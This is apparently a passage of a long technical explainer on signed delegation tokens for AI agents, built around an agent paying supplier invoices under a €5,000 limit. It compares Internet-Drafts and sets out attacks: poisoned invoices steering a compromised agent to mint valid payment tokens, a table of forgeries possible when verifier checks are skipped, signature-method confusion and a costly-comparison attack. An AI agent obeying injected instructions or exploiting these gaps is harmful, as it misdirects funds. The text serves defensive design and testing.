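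Omitting an argument has a different effect in Niyikiza's draft, where a token that constrains at least one argument of a tool permits only calls with exactly the arguments it names. A child token that names the payee but not the amount would permit only payments with no stated amount. If the bank's interface took a missing amount to mean the whole balance due, the executor could pay far more than €2,000.

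Adding an argument can be just as harmful. Suppose the payment agent adds a third rule to the executor's token, that `from_account` must be the company's reserve account. The parent permits only calls that name a payee and an amount, and for those the bank takes the money from the usual account. The child therefore permits payments from the reserve account, which the parent forbids, even though the added rule looks like a restriction. To prevent this, Niyikiza requires parent and child to name the same arguments, unless the parent placed no constraints on the tool.

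Asor's draft allows the same edit. A parent with no rule about the source account permits every source account, so limiting the child to one of them narrows the child's authority. A developer who reused one draft's comparison code for the other could therefore introduce a serious security hole.

Both drafts also require the bank to refuse the request if it finds a constraint it doesn't recognize. Niyikiza keeps the laxer JWT rule for the token's top-level fields, so the bank would still ignore an unfamiliar limit that a designer put there instead of among the constraints.

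Anyone who registers a new type in Niyikiza's scheme must also supply a comparison procedure. The procedure must always finish, never approve a child wider than its parent, and give the same answer in every implementation. Even a list of account numbers could fail the last requirement if one bank ignored spaces in the numbers and another did not.

### Trimming a request or refusing it

Suppose the executor asks the payment agent for authority to pay suppliers B and D up to €4,000. In Asor's draft, the payment agent computes the overlap between its own authority and the request, so the executor receives a token for supplier B only, up to €2,000. Software that follows this method correctly can't produce a token wider than its parent. A compromised payment agent still could, so the bank has to compare each token with its parent.

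*L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents that create other agents. If a request goes beyond the parent's grant, the system refuses the whole request rather than trimming it.

Trimming keeps work moving, but it hides that someone asked for too much. The executor may not find out that supplier D is missing until the bank turns down the payment. It may also adapt in ways nobody intended, such as paying a €4,000 invoice in two halves to stay within the €2,000 limit. A refusal exposes the mismatch immediately. It also warns the company of a possible attack, since an agent that suddenly asks to pay an unknown supplier may have read a poisoned invoice. For payments, refusal seems the better default. Trimming makes more sense where a partial result is still useful, such as when an agent searches only the folders it may read.

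### Limits that have no natural order

Amounts and lists are easy to compare, but a grant can contain other kinds of limit. *Overlaying Governance*, by Amjad Ibrahim and Yong Li of Huawei, distinguishes six types of delegation:

- Full delegation lets the agent do everything that the person can do.
- Scoped delegation covers only some of the person's actions or resources, such as payments to three suppliers.
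- Conditional delegation applies only while something is true, for example while the request comes from the company's network.
- Temporal delegation is a conditional delegation that depends on time, like Dana's 17:00 deadline.
- Depth-bounded delegation limits how many further times agents may pass the authority on.
- Group delegation takes effect only if several people authorize it, such as two of three managers.

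Most of these can be combined, as in Dana's grant, which is scoped, temporal and depth-bounded. Deadlines and depths are numbers, so a verifier can compare them directly. Conditions are harder to compare. "From the company's network" and "on secure hardware" both restrict an agent, but neither implies the other, so requiring both narrows the grant but replacing one with the other does not.

Ibrahim and Li point out that narrowing requires an ordering of scopes, and that the ordering depends on the field. No general rule can determine whether permission to edit a supplier's record is less than permission to pay the supplier. Where an ordering exists, an organization can write it down. Asor's draft, for example, has a "rank" constraint for ordered lists, such as whether data may go nowhere, only inside the company, or anywhere. Where no ordering exists, the safe choice is to let a child keep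 a permission or drop it, but never exchange it for another.

### Three valid tokens and €6,000

Suppose the orchestrator has several invoices and starts three payment agents instead of one. It gives each a token to spend up to €2,000. All three tokens are valid, and each is narrower than the orchestrator's own. Together, though, the agents can spend €6,000, which is more than the €5,000 total Dana approved.

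No comparison between a child and its parent can detect this. The subset test checks one call at a time, and the parent permits each of the three payments. The total depends on which payments have already happened, and a signed token doesn't change when someone uses it. Even a single agent could overspend by using its token repeatedly.

A budget field in the token does not necessarily limit the agents' total spending. In AIP, Prakash defines the budget as a ceiling for each token, not a running balance. When an agent makes a call, the verifier checks only that the declared budget is not negative. The software that runs the agents has to add up what they have spent.

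*Global Coherence* (2026) states as a proposition that agents that check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. If the budget is 10 and nothing has been spent, two agents can each validly spend 6, for a total of 12. Adding more checks between the agents doesn't help, because no agent can see the total. The paper suggests either a central ledger that checks the total whenever an agent spends, or separate quotas that add up to the budget.

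Quotas let agents work without contacting a ledger, but they can leave one agent holding money that another needs. If the orchestrator splits Dana's €5,000 equally among three agents, each gets €1,666.66, and none of them can pay the €1,800 invoice. The orchestrator could instead allocate €2,000, €2,000 and €1,000, but then only the first two agents could pay the invoice.

Someone also has to check that the quotas together stay within the budget. A dishonest orchestrator could sign three tokens for €2,000 each, and a bank that checked each chain separately would find nothing wrong. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, observe that two agents may hold the same narrow permission when only one of them is allowed to spend the last unit of the budget. Narrowing tokens offline cannot determine which one.

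In Dana's case, the bank could keep the ledger itself. All three chains start from the same root token, so the bank could add up every payment made under that token's identifier. The company and the bank would still have to agree on how to state the €5,000, which Niyikiza's core constraints cannot express. If the suppliers' invoices went through two banks, neither would see the total.

### Where the money is while nobody knows

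In several agent systems, an agent already loses any budget it hands to another agent. In *Concordat* (2026), a framework for coordinating agents, a child's allowance comes out of its parent's, so the two cannot spend the same money. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with €5,000 could give a child −€1,000 and end up with €6,000. Version 0.0.4 fixed this bug.

*AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, reserves each sub-agent's limit from its parent's remaining budget and also debits every payment from the parent. *FactGate* (2026) uses a single ledger for a root grant and everything derived from it, but counts the facts that agents retrieve from a database instead of money. Each ledger covers only one root, so approving two roots for the same data doubles the allowance. Dana could make the same mistake by approving the task twice, which would let her agents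 spend €10,000.

A correct ledger can still fail when a message gets lost. Suppose the three agents hold €2,000, €2,000 and €1,000. The first spends its full share. The second sends a €2,000 payment, but the bank's reply never arrives. After a minute the orchestrator assumes the payment failed and gives the €2,000 to the third agent, which spends €3,000 in two payments. If the second agent's payment then goes through, the agents have spent €7,000.

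Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep the money set aside until there is proof of what happened. Their ledger must always satisfy this equation, shown here with the figures for the moment when the reply goes missing:

```
available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued
  1,000   +     0      +    0     +    2,000    +   2,000   +     0     = 5,000
```

The doubtful €2,000 stays in quarantine until the bank confirms that it made the payment or proves that it didn't. The ledger can also write the money off permanently, but waiting alone never makes it spendable again. If the bank doesn't respond, Dana's agents lose the use of €2,000 for the afternoon. This is a reasonable tradeoff for payments, because she can always issue a new grant but may not be able to recover a duplicate payment.

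Zhu and Wang prove that their design keeps spending within the budget through crashes, repeated messages and network failures if every payment goes through a trustworthy gateway. They support the proof with automated checks of small models and with tests in which they deliberately crashed two cooperating processes, but not with use in production. They also show that agents cut off from one another risk overspending if they all keep access to the same unallocated money, so a design that works entirely offline must divide the budget in advance.

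### Limits that depend on earlier actions

*Bounded Agents*, by the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga, extends this approach from money to other kinds of harm. A gateway outside the language model keeps a record of the whole session and checks each proposed action against it. The record includes ceilings on delegation depth, total potential damage (the "blast radius"), the number of irreversible actions, data sensitivity, the mixing of domains, and computing cost. These ceilings can fall but not rise as authority passes down the chain, and whatever a parent agent has already used counts against its child's ceilings from the start.

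Muruaga gives every resource a damage score between 0 and 1. An agent can reach a resource only if its score fits within what remains of the agent's ceiling:

```
damage score ≤ ceiling − amount already used
```

By default, each hop reduces the ceiling to 70% of the previous one, so if the orchestrator starts at 1.0, the payment agent gets 0.7. In Muruaga's illustrative scores, reaching a shared team document rates 0.40 and sending an email outside the company rates 0.78. The orchestrator can do either at first, but the payment agent can reach only the document. If the orchestrator has already used 0.40, the payment agent begins with 0.30 (0.7 minus 0.40) and can't reach the document either.

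From this, Muruaga proves that the resources within an agent's reach never grow from one hop to the next, assuming that scopes narrow, the scores stay consistent, and every agent inherits its parent's past use. But the proof covers a single chain, and the three payment agents are on three different chains. If the orchestrator starts them all before anyone acts, each begins with 0.7, for a total of 2.1, and the theorem still holds for each. To prevent the €6,000 problem, all three agents must share one counter that the gateway updates before every action. None of the six ceilings limits the amount of money paid out, so the company would also have to add one for Dana's €5,000.

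The second theorem concerns actions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Dana's company might let an agent update supplier records and make payments, but not both in one session, because an attacker could then change an account number and send money to it. Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden outcome if the list of forbidden combinations is complete, the list stays fixed during the session, and the gateway considers actions one at a time. The first condition is hard to meet because someone has to think of every dangerous combination beforehand.

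In the main experiment, Muruaga simulated a completely compromised model by inserting an attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one. Across 609 task-attack pairs, the success rate of attempts to send data or money out fell from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. But in another benchmark, where each attack was a single harmful action within the agent's permissions, 60.4% still succeeded. Muruaga wrote the rules for each test environment, and every benchmark was synthetic, so an organization with less complete rules should expect worse results.

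These guarantees require a lot of shared state. The gateway has to store the signed grant, the order of past actions, the budgets used so far, any human approvals, and an append-only log. If the log is unavailable, the gateway blocks the action. It also keeps no state between sessions, and in one of Muruaga's tests an attacker succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it out in another. A bank that only checks a chain of tokens offline has none of this information, so it would also need a ledger or a gateway.

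### Who chooses the narrower scope

The subset test ensures that the executor's authority stays within the payment agent's, but somebody still has to decide which part of that authority the executor should get.

In AESP and FactGate, a person approves every child grant. This works for a few sub-agents, but a job that starts hundreds would send Dana more requests than she could reasonably review. *Bounded Agents* derives the scope from a role that the company defines in advance, such as "executor". This requires no attention from Dana, but the company can't know in advance that this particular executor will need exactly €1,800 for supplier B.

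Niyikiza lets the delegating agent choose because it knows those details, but that agent also reads the invoices. A poisoned invoice from supplier C could cause the payment agent to write a valid token for paying supplier C exactly €2,000. Niyikiza acknowledges that a compromised agent can narrow a token to suit an attacker.

A language model could also choose the permissions in a separate step, working from a description of the executor's task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes two systems that select permissions by how closely their meaning matches the task. El Helou and colleagues (2025) have the authorization server issue tokens with the matching scopes. CAPMAS (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) combines this kind of selection with macaroons.

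As Zhou and Zhang note, the cryptography prevents later agents from widening the scope, but the choice of permissions may still depend on a model. If the model wrongly decides that paying an invoice requires permission to edit supplier records, the macaroon will include that permission, provided the parent had it. If the model leaves out a permission the executor needs, the job fails, and the error shows up quickly because someone complains. An unnecessary permission can go unnoticed until an attacker uses it, so anyone testing such a system should measure the two error rates separately.

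*Bounded Agents* gives some idea of how much harm each kind can do, although Muruaga wrote its restrictions by hand rather than having a model choose them. When he removed a single forbidden combination, the success rate of data-stealing attacks on one benchmark rose from 0% to 39.9%. On another, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because a simple classifier put two types of data-export tool in the wrong category. Restrictions that were too tight also did harm. In the banking tests, agents completed 68.8% of legitimate tasks without the system, 50.0% under its strictest setting, and 58.8% with simulated human approval for sensitive actions.

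It would be safer to let the model choose only which of Dana's invoices to pay next, and have ordinary software copy the account number and amount from the accounts system into the executor's token. A poisoned invoice might then change the order of payments, but it could not set the payee or the amount.

### How long a chain may become

Dana's root token allows at most two hops after the orchestrator, one to the payment agent and one to the executor. In Niyikiza's draft, any agent can lower that maximum for the agents after it, but none can raise it. Asor recommends a low maximum, such as five, which is also AESP's default.

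In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (2026), Alan Karp, who has worked on capabilities for decades, argues that such limits make systems less secure. His first objection is that they require the issuer to know how the recipient organizes its work, which is close to the SPKI group's reason for rejecting them. If Dana's company put a fraud-checking agent between the payment agent and the executor, the bank would refuse every payment until she approved a new root grant, because the draft offers no way to raise the maximum within a chain.

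Karp's second objection, which Niyikiza shares, is that a tight depth limit discourages narrowing. Suppose someone at the maximum depth may both query and update a database, and wants to run a query with a program they don't fully trust. They should give the program a token that only allows queries, but the depth limit forbids it. So they hand over their own credential, which also lets the program update the database. The program's actions then appear in the log as theirs. Even if a system could stop people from sharing credentials, they could still make requests on the program's behalf.

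He would replace the ban with a request, such as "Please do not delegate" or "Only delegate according to this policy", and have people record a reason whenever they depart from it. The organization could then learn from the exceptions.

Murray and Grove, in *Non-Delegatable Authorities in Capability Systems*, present a way to give a program an authority that it cannot share in exactly the same form with anyone else, which people had thought impossible in capability systems. Their technique answers the objection that a ban on delegation is unenforceable, but it does not address Karp's point about acting on someone else's behalf.

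His proposal relies on most people wanting to follow the policy. An agent that has read a poisoned invoice may not try to follow it, and can invent a plausible reason for every exception. A faulty agent might also create sub-agents endlessly, and a verifier needs a maximum chain length so that it doesn't have to check endless chains. Niyikiza adds that every hop brings in another agent whose choices the bank has to rely on. These are good reasons to limit the length of a chain, but they don't justify a tight limit.

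Even a low limit on the number of hops allows many agents. If each agent passes authority to ten others, two hops produce 110 tokens and five produce 111,110. Asor's draft leaves control of that number to the surrounding infrastructure, so a company worried about runaway agents should limit how many sub-agents each agent may start.

For Dana's task, a maximum of four hops after the orchestrator would leave room for a fraud check and for the executor to narrow the authority once more. The company's software could report any chain longer than the expected two hops, which would keep most of the benefit of Karp's exception log without depending on the agents' honesty.

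## Verifying the whole chain

At 15:20 the bank receives three tokens, a request to pay €1,800 to supplier B, and a fresh proof signed by the executor. It has never seen these tokens and starts with only its trust anchor, the company's public key.

The most complete checking procedure is Niyikiza's, in an individual Internet-Draft (version -01, 15 June 2026) that expires on 17 December. The procedure needs the tokens in order from the root, the trust anchors, the name of the tool, the arguments of the call, and the proof. Once decoded, the executor's proof looks like this:

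```json
{
  "jti": "c980f2a1-4a37-4e88-bb3c-9defd37c1a45",
  "iat": 1796394000,
  "aat_id": "executor-0031",
  "aat_tool": "https://api.bank.example/pay",
  "aat_aud": "https://api.bank.example",
  "hta": { "payee": "account-B", "amount": 1800 }
}
```

The "aat_id" field contains the identifier of the executor's token, and "hta" contains the arguments.

### From the root token to the payment

The bank refuses the payment if any of these checks fails.

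1. Size. The bank rejects any token over 64 KiB and any chain over 256 KiB, the limits that the draft recommends. It also rejects a chain in which two tokens have the same identifier. It reads nothing else yet, because an attacker could have built the contents to crash or overload its software.

2. Root signature. The root token must verify under the company's public key. It must also have a depth of 0 and no parent hash.

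3. Child signatures. The root token contains the orchestrator's public key, and the payment agent's token must verify under that key. The executor's token must verify under the key in the payment agent's token. The bank always takes the key from the preceding token, never from the token it is checking.

4. Parent hashes. The bank hashes the root token's header and claims and compares the result with "par_hash" in the payment agent's token. It then does the same for the payment agent's token and the executor's.

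5. Depth. The three depths must be 0, 1 and 2. No token may exceed its parent's maximum, its own maximum or the bank's general limit.

6. Times. The tokens expire at 17:00, 17:00 and 15:24, so none has expired and none outlasts its parent. No token may be dated earlier than its parent or more than 30 seconds ahead of the bank's clock.

7. Narrowing. The bank applies the comparison rules to both links. The payment agent's token permits exactly what the root permits, which is allowed, and the executor's token permits less.

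8. The call. The payee and amount must satisfy the executor's token. The bank doesn't need to compare them with the earlier tokens, because the narrowing check has established that those tokens permit the call too.

9. The proof. It must verify under the key in the executor's token, and its token identifier, tool and arguments must match the request. Its date must be close to the current time.

Niyikiza's procedure performs checks 3 to 7 on one link before moving to the next, and compares the hashes last. The order doesn't affect the outcome as long as the bank verifies each token's signature before relying on its contents.

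| Check the bank skips | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Size limits | Send huge chains that exhaust the bank's memory |
| Root signature | Write a root grant with no limits and sign it with their own key |
| Child signatures | Copy Dana's root token from a log and write a child token for their own key |
| Parent hashes | Move the executor's token from Dana's grant to Marek's |
| Depth | Extend the chain beyond the executor, which has no right to delegate |
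| Times | Pay supplier B at 19:00 with a token that expired at 15:24 |
| Narrowing | After taking over the payment agent, write a correctly signed token to pay €40,000 to supplier D |
| The call | After taking over the executor, use its token for supplier B to pay supplier D |
| Signature on the proof | Make payments with a chain copied from a log |
| Arguments in the proof | Change the payee on the way to the bank, if the token permits several |
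| Identifier of the proof | Submit the same payment twice |

The arguments in the proof matter less for the executor than for the agents before it. The executor's token permits only one payee and one amount, so the bank would refuse an altered payee anyway. The payment agent's token permits three payees, so if that agent called the bank itself, only the signed arguments would reveal that someone had replaced supplier B with supplier C.

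The bank also needs its own fixed list of permitted signature methods, which it applies separately to each token and to the proof. A JWT's header states the method, but an attacker can write anything there, including "none", meaning the token has no signature. More subtly, the attacker can name an HMAC method, in which the same secret both creates and checks the tag. If the bank's software mistakenly uses the company's public key as that secret, the forged tag will match, because the attacker also knows the public key and can create the tag with it.

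When the orchestrator makes a payment itself, the chain has only one token. A verifier that checks for missing fields only when comparing parent and child tokens will not check that token. Niyikiza's procedure avoids this by checking the root token's required fields separately.

### A valid signature from the wrong key

Asor's individual Internet-Draft includes most of the same checks in eight steps, one of which is to check a list of revoked tokens. The first step in version -00, dated 27 August 2026, requires the bank to verify every token's signature but specifies a key only for the root, which "MUST verify under a trusted root key". Version -01 (September 2026, expiring on 7 March 2027) leaves this step unchanged, so it still doesn't specify keys for the other tokens.

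The gap lets anyone with a copy of Dana's root token sign a child token for their own key. If they repeat her payees and limit, a bank that follows Asor's text literally finds nothing wrong. They can also sign the DPoP proof, because the child token names their key as the holder. The root token is now in effect a bearer token, even though its holder key should have made the copy useless.

The format makes it hard to guess what was left out. Asor's tokens contain only a fingerprint of the holder's key, so the bank can't take the key from the parent token as it does in Niyikiza's design. It has to find the key somewhere else, and neither version specifies where. If the child's header supplies the key, the bank must compare that key's fingerprint with the one in the parent.

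*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison an explicit step. It is an individual Internet-Draft from Huawei (version -03, 24 July 2026) that expires on 25 January 2027. Each child's header includes the public key that verifies its signature, and the verifier rejects the chain unless the key's fingerprint matches the one in the parent. Asor could close the gap with a similar rule, which would add one short comparison per link.

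### Other differences between the drafts

Dana's "del_max_depth" of 2 is high enough under Niyikiza's rule but not under Asor's:

```
Niyikiza:  last depth ≤ maximum    2 ≤ 2    accept
Asor:      last depth < maximum    2 < 2    refuse
```

Asor defines the field as the maximum length of the chain, and Dana's chain has three tokens, which explains the result. Raising the value to 3 would satisfy Asor's rule, but a bank that used Niyikiza's rule would then accept a fourth token. A company that deals with both kinds of bank would need to know each bank's rule before issuing the grant.

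Asor's procedure also fails to enforce a maximum that an agent has lowered. Suppose the root allows five tokens, and the orchestrator lowers the maximum to two so that the payment agent can't delegate. The payment agent writes a third token anyway and gives it a maximum of two. The bank confirms that no child has raised the maximum, but it compares the length of the chain only with the root's limit of five, so it accepts the third token. Niyikiza's procedure does enforce a lowered maximum, because it compares each token's depth with its parent's maximum. In that procedure, the orchestrator would set the maximum to 1, and the bank would refuse the third token because its depth is 2.

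The audience is another weak point, because Asor's tokens must have one but the rules for narrowing don't mention it. If a second bank trusts the company's key, the payment agent could address the executor's token to that bank even though the root token was addressed only to the first. The second bank would accept the token if it checked only the last token's audience. Version -00 stated that audiences were pinned, but version -01 dropped that statement. Li and colleagues require every audience in a child token to appear in its parent's.

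Version -01 does improve the handling of JSON. Suppose a token contains the field "max" twice, with the values 2000 and 20000. Some software uses the first value and some the last, so the bank's gateway could approve a payment under one limit while its ledger applies the other. Asor now requires the verifier to reject any token that repeats a field name or isn't written in one standard form of JSON. Niyikiza requires that standard form only for the proof, so that 1800 and 1800.0 count as the same amount.

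The drafts also differ in what the final proof covers. Li and colleagues use a modified DPoP proof with a hash of the complete chain but no payee or amount. Niyikiza's proof includes the payee and amount, but it refers to the last token only by an identifier that the payment agent chose. A dishonest payment agent could write another token for the executor under Marek's grant and give it the same identifier. If the agent intercepted the executor's proof before the bank received it, the agent could present that proof with Marek's chain. The bank would pay on Marek's authority and record the executor as the agent that requested the payment. Adding a hash of the last token to the proof would prevent this, since that token already contains its parent's hash.

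Li and colleagues deliberately omit parent hashes. Their hash of the chain stops an outsider from rearranging the tokens in a captured request. The executor can still move its own token to Marek's grant, because it can sign a new proof for the altered chain. They recommend a different key for every token. If the payment agent did this, the key in Marek's chain would no longer match the signature on the executor's token.

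### Paying the same invoice twice

A request that passes every check so far will pass them again if the bank receives it a second time. A faulty proxy might deliver the executor's request three times, with a valid chain and a valid proof each time. If the bank kept a running total, it would pay €1,800 twice and reject the third payment for exceeding Dana's €5,000 total limit. Otherwise, it would pay all three times.

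The date in the proof limits how long a copy works. Niyikiza recommends accepting proofs dated up to 30 seconds before or after the bank's clock, which gives an attacker at most about a minute to use a copy. Cloud services with well-synchronized clocks can reduce the tolerance to between 5 and 10 seconds. A simpler method divides time into 30-second blocks and accepts proofs from the current block or the one before. These limits are good enough for reading a document, but even a second is long enough to repeat a payment.

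The bank therefore has to store the identifier of each proof it accepts and refuse any repeat. Niyikiza requires this for payments, deletions and other actions with side effects. The store can be small, because the bank can delete an identifier once the proof is too old to pass the time check. But if copies reach two of the bank's servers at the same moment, each server may look for the identifier before the other has saved it. The servers need a shared store that looks up and saves an identifier in a single operation. While the store is down, the bank has to refuse payments.

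Checking a chain "offline" means only that the bank doesn't contact the company's authorization server. Asor describes the eight steps as free of side effects, so they can't record which proofs the bank has seen. Yet the test chains listed in version -00 include a replayed token. A bank using Asor's procedure would have to add this record through its DPoP software.

A store at one service also doesn't protect another. If the bank and a separate payment processor both accept Dana's chain, an attacker could capture a proof sent to one and use it at the other. The optional "aat_aud" field prevents this by identifying the service the proof is for. Niyikiza recommends requiring it wherever several services could accept the same chain.

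An attacker who briefly controls the executor's signing software could instead prepare proofs with future dates to use later. Where this is a risk, Li and colleagues recommend that the server send the client a nonce to include in the signature, since the attacker can't predict it. This adds an exchange of messages before the payment.

Stored identifiers don't solve honest retries. Suppose the bank makes the payment but its reply gets lost. The executor tries again and, as the draft requires, creates a proof with a new identifier, so the bank treats it as a new request. For valuable operations, Niyikiza recommends adding a safeguard in the payment application.

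An invoice number would work well. Dana's root grant could list the approved invoice numbers, and the payment agent could narrow the executor's token to one of them. The bank would then refuse to pay the same invoice twice, even if the second request came from another agent with its own token. The company has to include the invoice argument in the root token because agents can't add it later.

### Where to put the verifier

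The verifier can run next to the agent's tool, at a gateway or in the service that performs the action. Tenuo, Niyikiza's company, publishes the reference implementation. Its software can run inside the agent's process, in a separate program beside it or at a gateway.

The verifier would run inside the executor's process and check each call just before the payment function runs. This stops a language model from paying the wrong payee, as long as the model can only request calls and can't change the program. But an attacker who controls the whole process can skip the function and contact the bank directly, so this check can't replace one at the bank.

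A gateway puts the procedure and the store of identifiers in one place, so the bank doesn't have to add them to every internal service. But it protects only the requests that pass through it. Suppose the bank still has an older interface for uploading batches of payments, and the company's "payments-service" account still works there. An agent that can read that account's key can pay any supplier without presenting or forging a token, because the request never reaches the verifier.

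The company should withdraw such credentials when it introduces delegation chains. In Sweeney's design, the agent never receives the bank's token, so it has no credential to present on another path. The bank's ledger service can refuse any payment that arrives without a transaction token from the gateway. Someone should also send a request without a delegation chain to every interface that can move money and confirm that each one refuses it.

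The safest place to verify a payment's chain is the bank's payment service, since it can compare the token with the exact payee and amount it is about to use. Li and colleagues allow a resource server to hand the chain checks to a trusted validation service, but the server must still check the proof and enforce the resulting limits. If the validation service approved the chain but the payment service didn't enforce the limits, supplier D could still receive €40,000.

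Even a well-placed verifier can check only the values of a call's arguments. Suppose "account-B" is a label for an entry in the bank's address book. If an attacker changes the entry, the call still matches the token and the money goes to the wrong account. Niyikiza leaves it to the tool to connect an argument with the right resource. An account number in the grant would be safer than a label.

A verifier can also be in place but switched off. Tenuo's development mode relaxes the requirement for trusted root keys to make sample code easier to run. Tenuo tells operators to turn off the "dry_run" setting in production and to have every verifier require a token. Niyikiza's guarantees depend on an honest verifier that follows the procedure, and the company can't tell from a chain whether the bank made the checks.

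### Size and speed

Dana's chain is between 3 and 12 kilobytes without the proof, based on Niyikiza's estimate of 1 to 4 kilobytes per token. Common proxies and load balancers accept only 4 to 8 kilobytes of request headers and return error 431 for anything larger. The executor's token is probably near the lower end of Niyikiza's estimate, since it has one tool and two constraints, but a grant with several tools and long lists of payees would easily exceed the header limit. A proxy could block a chain far below the bank's 256 KiB limit, which is why the draft recommends sending the chain in the request body.

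Li and colleagues nevertheless send the whole chain in the standard authorization header. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) defines a new header for it. That draft (version -01, September 2026, expiring on 6 March 2027) also requires the verifier to check every link, not only the last. Anyone who adopts either format should measure real chains against the header size limits of every proxy on the route.

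Dana's payment requires four signature checks, three for the tokens and one for the proof. Solana Compass' *Overclock Validator's narya-ed25519 Cuts Solana Signature-Verify Tile Count* reports a benchmark of Ed25519, the signature method that Niyikiza and Asor both require verifiers to support. A standard software library took about 27 microseconds per signature on one core of a recent desktop processor, for messages of 1,232 bytes, so four checks would take about 0.11 milliseconds. A specialized library reduced the time to 4.7 microseconds per signature, but most of that gain comes from checking eight signatures at once, so the bank would have to combine signatures from different requests.

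Tenuo advertises verification in under 50 microseconds but doesn't state the length of the chain. At 27 microseconds per signature, 50 microseconds allows only one check, so the figure presumably comes from a very short chain or faster software. In Prakash's measurements, longer Agent Identity Protocol chains also took less than a millisecond to verify. These delays are negligible compared with a language model's response time or even an ordinary network call.

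A chain built by an attacker could take much longer to check, because Niyikiza's sample code compares two `all` constraints by trying one pairing of rules after another. Suppose Dana's grant leaves the payment reference unrestricted, and an attacker has taken over the orchestrator. The attacker writes a token whose `all` constraint on the reference contains 15 interchangeable rules and a different sixteenth, then a child token that omits the sixteenth. The child is invalid, but the sample code would try more than a trillion arrangements before rejecting it, even though both tokens could be only a few kilobytes.

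The draft allows a faster matching algorithm, Hopcroft-Karp, which avoids this search. A bank should use it or set a low maximum on the number of rules in an `all` constraint. Li and colleagues also suggest caching the result once the bank has checked a chain, which saves work when an agent makes many calls. The bank must still check each new proof and discard the cached result when a token expires or is revoked.

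### Chains that a test suite must reject

A useful test changes only one thing and gives the result a valid signature. If a tester edits €1,800 to €18,000 in a finished token, the old signature no longer matches, so the bank rejects the token whether or not its narrowing check works. To test narrowing, the tester has to sign the wider token with the payment agent's real key.

The bank's test suite should contain at least these cases, all of which must fail:

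- a root token signed with an unknown key
- a child token with a valid signature from a key other than its parent's holder key
- a token marked as unsigned, or one that names an HMAC method
- the executor's token placed after Marek's tokens
- a chain with the payment agent's token missing, repeated or out of order
- a token beyond the root's maximum depth, and one beyond a maximum that an agent lowered
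- an expired token, a child that outlasts its parent, and a child dated earlier than its parent
- a child with a higher limit, an additional payee or a missing constraint
- a token with an unknown type of constraint or a duplicate field name
- a valid chain presented with a payment that the last token doesn't permit
- a proof that is too old, comes from another key, or was made for another service or other arguments
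- a proof that the bank has already accepted, sent both later and at the same moment to another server
- a chain that contains a revoked token, if the bank supports revocation
- a chain just over the size limit

The suite also needs valid chains, because a verifier that refused everything would pass all of these tests. One valid chain should end exactly at the maximum depth, where Niyikiza's and Asor's rules differ.

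Asor's draft comes with a software library and a set of test chains. Version -00 lists these test categories: widened scope, an exceeded limit, a substituted parent, excessive depth, a late expiry, a revoked entry and a replayed token. Version -01 adds wildcard and JSON errors. Neither version lists a child token signed with the wrong key, so a bank could pass every listed category of test and still accept the child token the attacker made from Dana's root token. Tenuo's test suite does check that a child's issuer is its parent's holder, under the rule "You can only delegate what you hold".

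### How far the narrowing rules have been proved

The comparison rules need more than ordinary testing, because a single wrong rule would let an agent widen its authority with valid signatures. Niyikiza describes three verification methods. Alloy, a modelling tool suited to lists and sets, searches every arrangement up to a fixed size for one that breaks the rules. Z3, an automated theorem prover, handles numerical ranges and the structure of constraints. Randomly generated tests then check whether the Rust code follows the rules.

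The June draft describes this work as in progress. Alloy has so far found no counterexamples with up to eight constraints and eight values, which makes a simple mistake in the rules unlikely but doesn't rule out one that appears only in larger cases. The June draft's cautious description is therefore more reliable than Tenuo's README, which describes the core rules as "formally verified". Asor's draft reports no formal verification.

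Tenuo has also written tests to connect the code with the formal models. One test takes an `any` constraint with two alternatives, removes one and checks that the software accepts the result. Such examples can reveal that a programmer misread a rule, but they don't prove that the code follows the rule for every input. A comment in the test file describing the program as "a perfect reflection of the math" is therefore an overstatement.

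A proof of the comparison rules also does not cover the rest of the procedure. The rules cover whether a child token permits more than its parent, but not who signed it. A complete proof of Asor's narrowing rules would not have revealed the missing check on the signing key, because the attacker's child token permits exactly what Dana's root token permits.

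## Ending authority early and renewing it

A token stays the same when the person who granted it withdraws her approval. Suppose that at 14:10, ten minutes after approving the task, Dana notices that an invoice from supplier C looks forged and presses "cancel". The payment agent holds a token that lasts until 17:00. At 14:09, that agent wrote a two-minute token for each of two executors, one handling supplier B and the other supplier C. How long these agents can keep paying depends on how the bank learns of the cancellation.

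| Method | The executors can pay until | The payment agent can pay until |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for expiry | 14:11 | 17:00 |
| A status list that the bank fetched at 14:08 and fetches again at 14:13 | 14:11 | 14:13 |
| A query to the company's server before every payment | 14:10 | 14:10 |
| A server that cancels the parent and everything derived from it within five seconds | 14:10:05 | 14:10:05 |

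### From 14:10 onwards

Asor recommends that tokens at the end of a chain last only seconds or minutes, so that they usually end by expiring (individual Internet-Draft, version -01, September 2026, expiring on 7 March 2027). This limits what a rogue executor can do after 14:11, but a rogue payment agent can still write new two-minute tokens until 17:00. To end everything quickly by expiry alone, the company would have to shorten the root token's lifetime, since a child token can't outlast its parent. With a five-minute root, the orchestrator would need 36 tokens to work from 14:00 to 17:00, and the agents below it would need new ones each time. The Agent Identity Protocol also relies on expiry, with lifetimes of under an hour, and Prakash leaves revocation to version 2.

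A status list lets the bank learn of a cancellation sooner. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines one as a long row of bits with a position for each token. The company updates, compresses, signs and publishes the list. The bank downloads the whole list and looks up the bits it needs, so one download covers thousands of tokens and the company can't tell which ones the bank is checking. The specification is an OAuth working-group draft (version -21, 21 June 2026) that has reached the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication as a Proposed Standard.

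The list shortens the payment agent's exposure from 170 minutes to three, but it doesn't shorten the executors' exposure because their tokens expire before the bank fetches the next list. A cancelled token works until it expires or the bank receives the updated list, whichever comes first, so fetching a list every five minutes adds little protection when tokens last only two.

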